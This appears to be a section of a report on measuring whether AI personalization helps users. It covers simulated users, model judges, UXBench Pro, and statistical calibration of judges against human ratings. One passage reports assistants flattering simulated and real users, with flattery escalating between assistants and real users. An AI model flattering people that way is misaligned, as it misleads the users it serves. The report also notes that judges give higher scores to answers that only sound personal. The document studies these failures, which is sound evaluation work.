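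### Answers that only sound personal

Model judges can also give higher personalization scores to answers that sound personal but aren't tailored to the user. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, told a model to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about the user. A judge scored these answers 1.78 for personalization on average, compared with 0.81 for ordinary answers.

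Their remedy is to assign the simulated users' preferences at random. In one run, users who write enthusiastically might want persuasive answers, and in another they might want the opposite. Suppose the judge gives a generic answer 4 points for persuasiveness. That answer earns +4 in runs where users want persuasion and −4 in runs where they don't, so its average is zero however biased the judge is. An assistant can do better than zero only by learning the preferences from the data. The best method predicted each user's preferred style from past messages and told the model to write in that style. Compared with the unpersonalized model, it won for up to 1.79 users for every one it lost. This shows the method can detect preferences, but the preferences are artificial, so nobody benefits from having them met.

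### PRISM-X with simulated participants

Kirk and colleagues repeated PRISM-X with a simulated twin of each participant. To create each twin, they gave GPT-4o the person's demographics, description of their values and statement of how an AI should behave. In one version, the twin read the participant's four conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it received only the instructions given to the participant, such as to discuss something controversial, then held its own conversations and ranked the models.

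Overall, the simulations came close to the human results. The twins' estimates of the four models' strengths correlated with the human estimates at 0.99 when the twins read the participants' transcripts, and at 0.98 when they held their own conversations. But these correlations rest on only four models, some of which were far apart in strength. The twins that read transcripts also got the order of the top two models wrong, which is the comparison that matters most for tailoring. They placed the model tuned on everyone's ratings above the one tuned on the individual's.

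Kirk and colleagues compared individual rankings using Kendall's tau. Four models form six pairs. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite orders, with the difference divided by six. It is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones. To estimate a ceiling for agreement, they compared each participant's ranking with the same person's ratings of the same conversations.

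| Compared with the participant's ranking | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order (approximate) | Same favorite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| Twin that held its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| Twin that read the participant's transcripts | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| Participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |

### Why the overall ranking says little about individuals

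A simulation can match the overall preferences of a population exactly and still be wrong about many of its members. Suppose 60 users out of 100 prefer detailed answers and 40 prefer brief ones. A simulator that assigns "detailed" to 60 users at random gets the totals right, but on average it matches only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of individuals. Using it to choose each user's style would suit fewer people than giving everyone detailed answers, which suits 60%.

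Something similar may have happened in PRISM-X. The published odds imply that participants ranked the individually tuned model first about a third of the time. Always guessing that model would therefore have identified a participant's favorite about as often as the twins that held their own conversations did.

Part of the problem was that the order of the models affected the twins' rankings. Twins that held their own conversations ranked the first model in their prompt best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2% of the time. People ranked the model in each screen position best between 23% and 29% of the time. Because the researchers randomized the order, this bias mostly cancels out across thousands of rankings, but it can still change the result of any single ranking.

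Simulated users also conversed differently from people. They wrote polished text, repeated details from their profiles and chose topics such as universal basic income and remote work. Only people brought up abortion or recent news. Simulated users flattered the assistant more, averaging 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 1.2 for people.

This changed how the assistants behaved. With people, more flattery from either side predicted more from the other in the next turn, but with simulated users, more flattery from the user predicted less from the assistant. A developer who tested only on simulated users could therefore miss escalating flattery between the assistant and real users.

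GPT-4o with a short profile is a fairly basic simulator, and Kirk and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to do better. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe simulations built from long interviews with 1,000 people. These predicted a person's survey answers 85% as accurately as the person's own answers from two weeks earlier. But survey answers are probably easier to predict than someone's reaction to a conversation that hasn't happened yet. A stronger model may not solve the problem either. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that simulated users consistently gave more positive feedback, and that more capable models were not reliably more realistic.

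### UXBench Pro

*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, October 2026) uses 1,000 cases from real users' logs from a Chinese AI assistant. Each case has a user profile with seven facets: how the user gives feedback, age, device price, intensity of AI use, role in life, region and schooling. Seven assistants answered every case with and without the profile, and a model judge compared the two answers.

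A judge that did not see the user's profile preferred the answer written without it in 62.5% of comparisons. When the judge saw the user's true profile, this fell to 54.8%, a drop of 7.7 percentage points. Replacing the true profile with a scrambled one removed 57% of that drop. About 4.4 points therefore depended on having the right profile, and the other 3.3 occurred even with a scrambled one.

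Even with the true profile, the judge preferred the personalized answer only 45.2% of the time. Answer length may be part of the reason. Six of the seven assistants wrote systematically shorter answers when they had a profile, and the assistants that shortened their answers most tended to lose most often. Personalized answers won 50.2% of comparisons at the start of a conversation, but only 41.2% later on, when the assistant could already draw on earlier messages.

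The results varied widely with users' feedback habits:

| User's feedback habit | Personalized answer preferred |
|---|---|
| Expressive (frequent, mixed feedback) | 62.8% |
| Critical (mostly negative) | 61.3% |
| Lenient (mostly positive) | 43.9% |
| Silent (almost none) | 39.5% |
| Light (occasional) | 38.1% |

This apparent crossover interaction is only a lead to follow up under the criteria for subgroup claims, because feedback habit is one of seven facets and the pattern has not been confirmed in new users. The judge could also have produced the pattern, since the profile describes a critical user as "dislike-prone" and the judge may respond to that phrase differently from how critical users respond to answers. The judge's training data also probably contain few choices by silent users, who rarely click anything.

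Models are generally weak at comparing groups of people. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on US survey questions. The models got the direction of differences between groups right 57% to 70% of the time, while two halves of the human sample agreed on the direction 95% of the time.

Hong and colleagues checked their judge against people, using 800 pairs of answers for which the logs recorded a real user's preference. The judge agreed with the user on 76.9% of pairs without the user's profile and 81.9% with it, while human annotators agreed with the user on 82.7%. The profile helped mainly when the answers differed in style, and hardly helped the judge recognize what the user needed.

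The results may not hold for ordinary use, because Hong and colleagues took all the cases from conversations that drew explicit negative feedback to make the test difficult. Many of the researchers also work on Tencent's assistant Yuanbao, and they built the judge on Hunyuan-3, one of the seven assistants tested. These ties are a reason for caution, more so about the ranking of assistants than about the comparison of each assistant with itself.

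### When the judge and the assistant have the same profile

The judge favored personalized answers more once it had the profile. The profile may have made it a better judge, as its higher agreement with real users suggests, or the judge may have rewarded answers for reflecting the text in its own prompt. The second explanation would make the test circular, because the assistant writes to fit the profile and the judge checks the answer against the same profile.

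Suppose the consultant's profile lists a preference for formal reports because the consultant once wrote for a very formal client. The assistant writes formally, the judge gives the report 9 out of 10, and the consultant spends 20 minutes rewriting it. Testing with a scrambled profile wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the drop in score would show only that the profile affects the score, not that it is accurate.

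Balepur and colleagues found this kind of gap in tests of a research tool that infers a profile from papers the user has chosen, then suggests ways to adapt its reports. Judges given synthetic users' profiles picked the personalized suggestions over generic ones 91% to 95% of the time. In a pilot with five real users, people liked about 60% of each kind. Five people are too few to be conclusive, and liking a suggestion is not the same as choosing between two, but the contrast is large.

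The team then interviewed 21 researchers for 90 minutes each while they used the tool. The researchers were satisfied with 73% of its output, but their complaints revealed nine common errors that the automated measures had missed, such as profiles that overgeneralized from a few papers and suggestions that were too narrow. Balepur and colleagues then gave four model judges the same information as the users and asked them to predict which outputs the users had disliked. The test included two liked outputs for each disliked one, and no judge did significantly better than the two-thirds accuracy of always answering "liked".

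Giving half of each user's history to the assistant and the other half to the judge can reduce the circularity, because a belief that rests on one unusual client would often appear in only one half. But *PersEvalBench* (2026) found that five model judges were unreliable on 403 scenarios even with the user's full history. When an answer made too little use of that history, the judges often detected a problem but got its direction wrong, while people did much better.

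### Where simulation is useful

Simulation works best for finding specific faults. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, a model judge that scored how badly answers overused stored preferences agreed closely with two human annotators (a weighted kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). A developer could use such a judge to check whether an update has made the assistant bring old preferences into unrelated answers. Simulation can also show whether answers change when the assistant has the right profile instead of a scrambled one. If they don't, there is little point in recruiting people to test whether that profile helps.

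Simulation can also help narrow a long list of designs before a trial, though it is more useful for ranking effects than for establishing whether they exist. Hullman and colleagues describe a test on 156 published experiments. Language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. A significant simulated result is therefore very weak evidence that people would respond. The sizes of simulated and human effects do correlate, at roughly 0.5 to 0.85 in two large comparisons, so a developer with 20 designs could reasonably test on people the five with the largest simulated effects.

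Kirk and colleagues advise anyone who simulates users to randomize the order of the options, start some conversations from current news, and make the simulated users write the way people do. *ConvApparel* (2026) recommends comparing simulated and human conversations on simple measures such as length and on users' frustration and satisfaction.

### Calibrating a judge on a sample of people

Combining many model scores with a few human ones can give an unbiased estimate at a lower cost than using people alone. Suppose a judge scores personalized and generic answers for 1,000 users, and a random 100 of those users also rate both answers. The estimated benefit is

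H + λ(J_all − J_sample)

where H is the average advantage of personalization in the 100 users' own ratings, J_all is the judge's average for all 1,000 users, J_sample is its average for the same 100, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. If H is 2.0 points, J_all is 6.0, J_sample is 6.5 and λ is 1, the estimate is 2.0 + (6.0 − 6.5) = 1.5 points. The judge exaggerates the advantage, but it does so in both of its averages, so the exaggeration cancels. What remains is a correction for having drawn a slightly favorable sample.

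The value of the judge depends on how well its scores track people's. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the number of people that the combined data are worth as

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

Here n is the number of people who gave ratings, N is the number of cases the judge scored, and ρ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. With 100 people and 1,000 cases, a ρ² of 0.4 makes the data equivalent to ratings from about 156 people, and a ρ² of 0.2 makes them equivalent to ratings from about 122. Arawjo recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and discarding a judge below 0.2. The PRISM-X twins that read transcripts had a Kendall's tau of 0.22, which converts roughly to a ρ² of 0.12. A judge that accurate would add the equivalent of only about 12 people to the 100.

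Arawjo also recommends having people rate at least 30 randomly chosen cases per version of the assistant. Developers should adjust the judge's instructions on separate data, because a judge tuned on the calibration sample will look more accurate than it is.

The correction is needed even when a judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, uncorrected judges produced the most false findings when their agreement with people was between 0.8 and 0.9, which researchers usually call almost perfect. A precise judge can make a small bias look like a real effect. If a judge favors personalized answers by one point and the score differences have a standard deviation of 10, the bias is more than three standard errors from zero over 1,000 cases.

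Human ratings of personalization must come from the users for whom the assistant wrote the answers. An annotator who sees only a user's profile can repeat the profile's mistakes, just as a model judge can. Claims about groups also need ratings from a sample of people in each group, since the model judge may be biased toward one group and against another.

The human measure can be time saved instead of a rating. If 100 consultants record how many minutes each version saves them, the same formula can estimate time saved from their records and the judge's scores. The scores may predict minutes so poorly that they add almost nothing to the estimate, but the consultants' records would still measure the benefit directly in a small trial.
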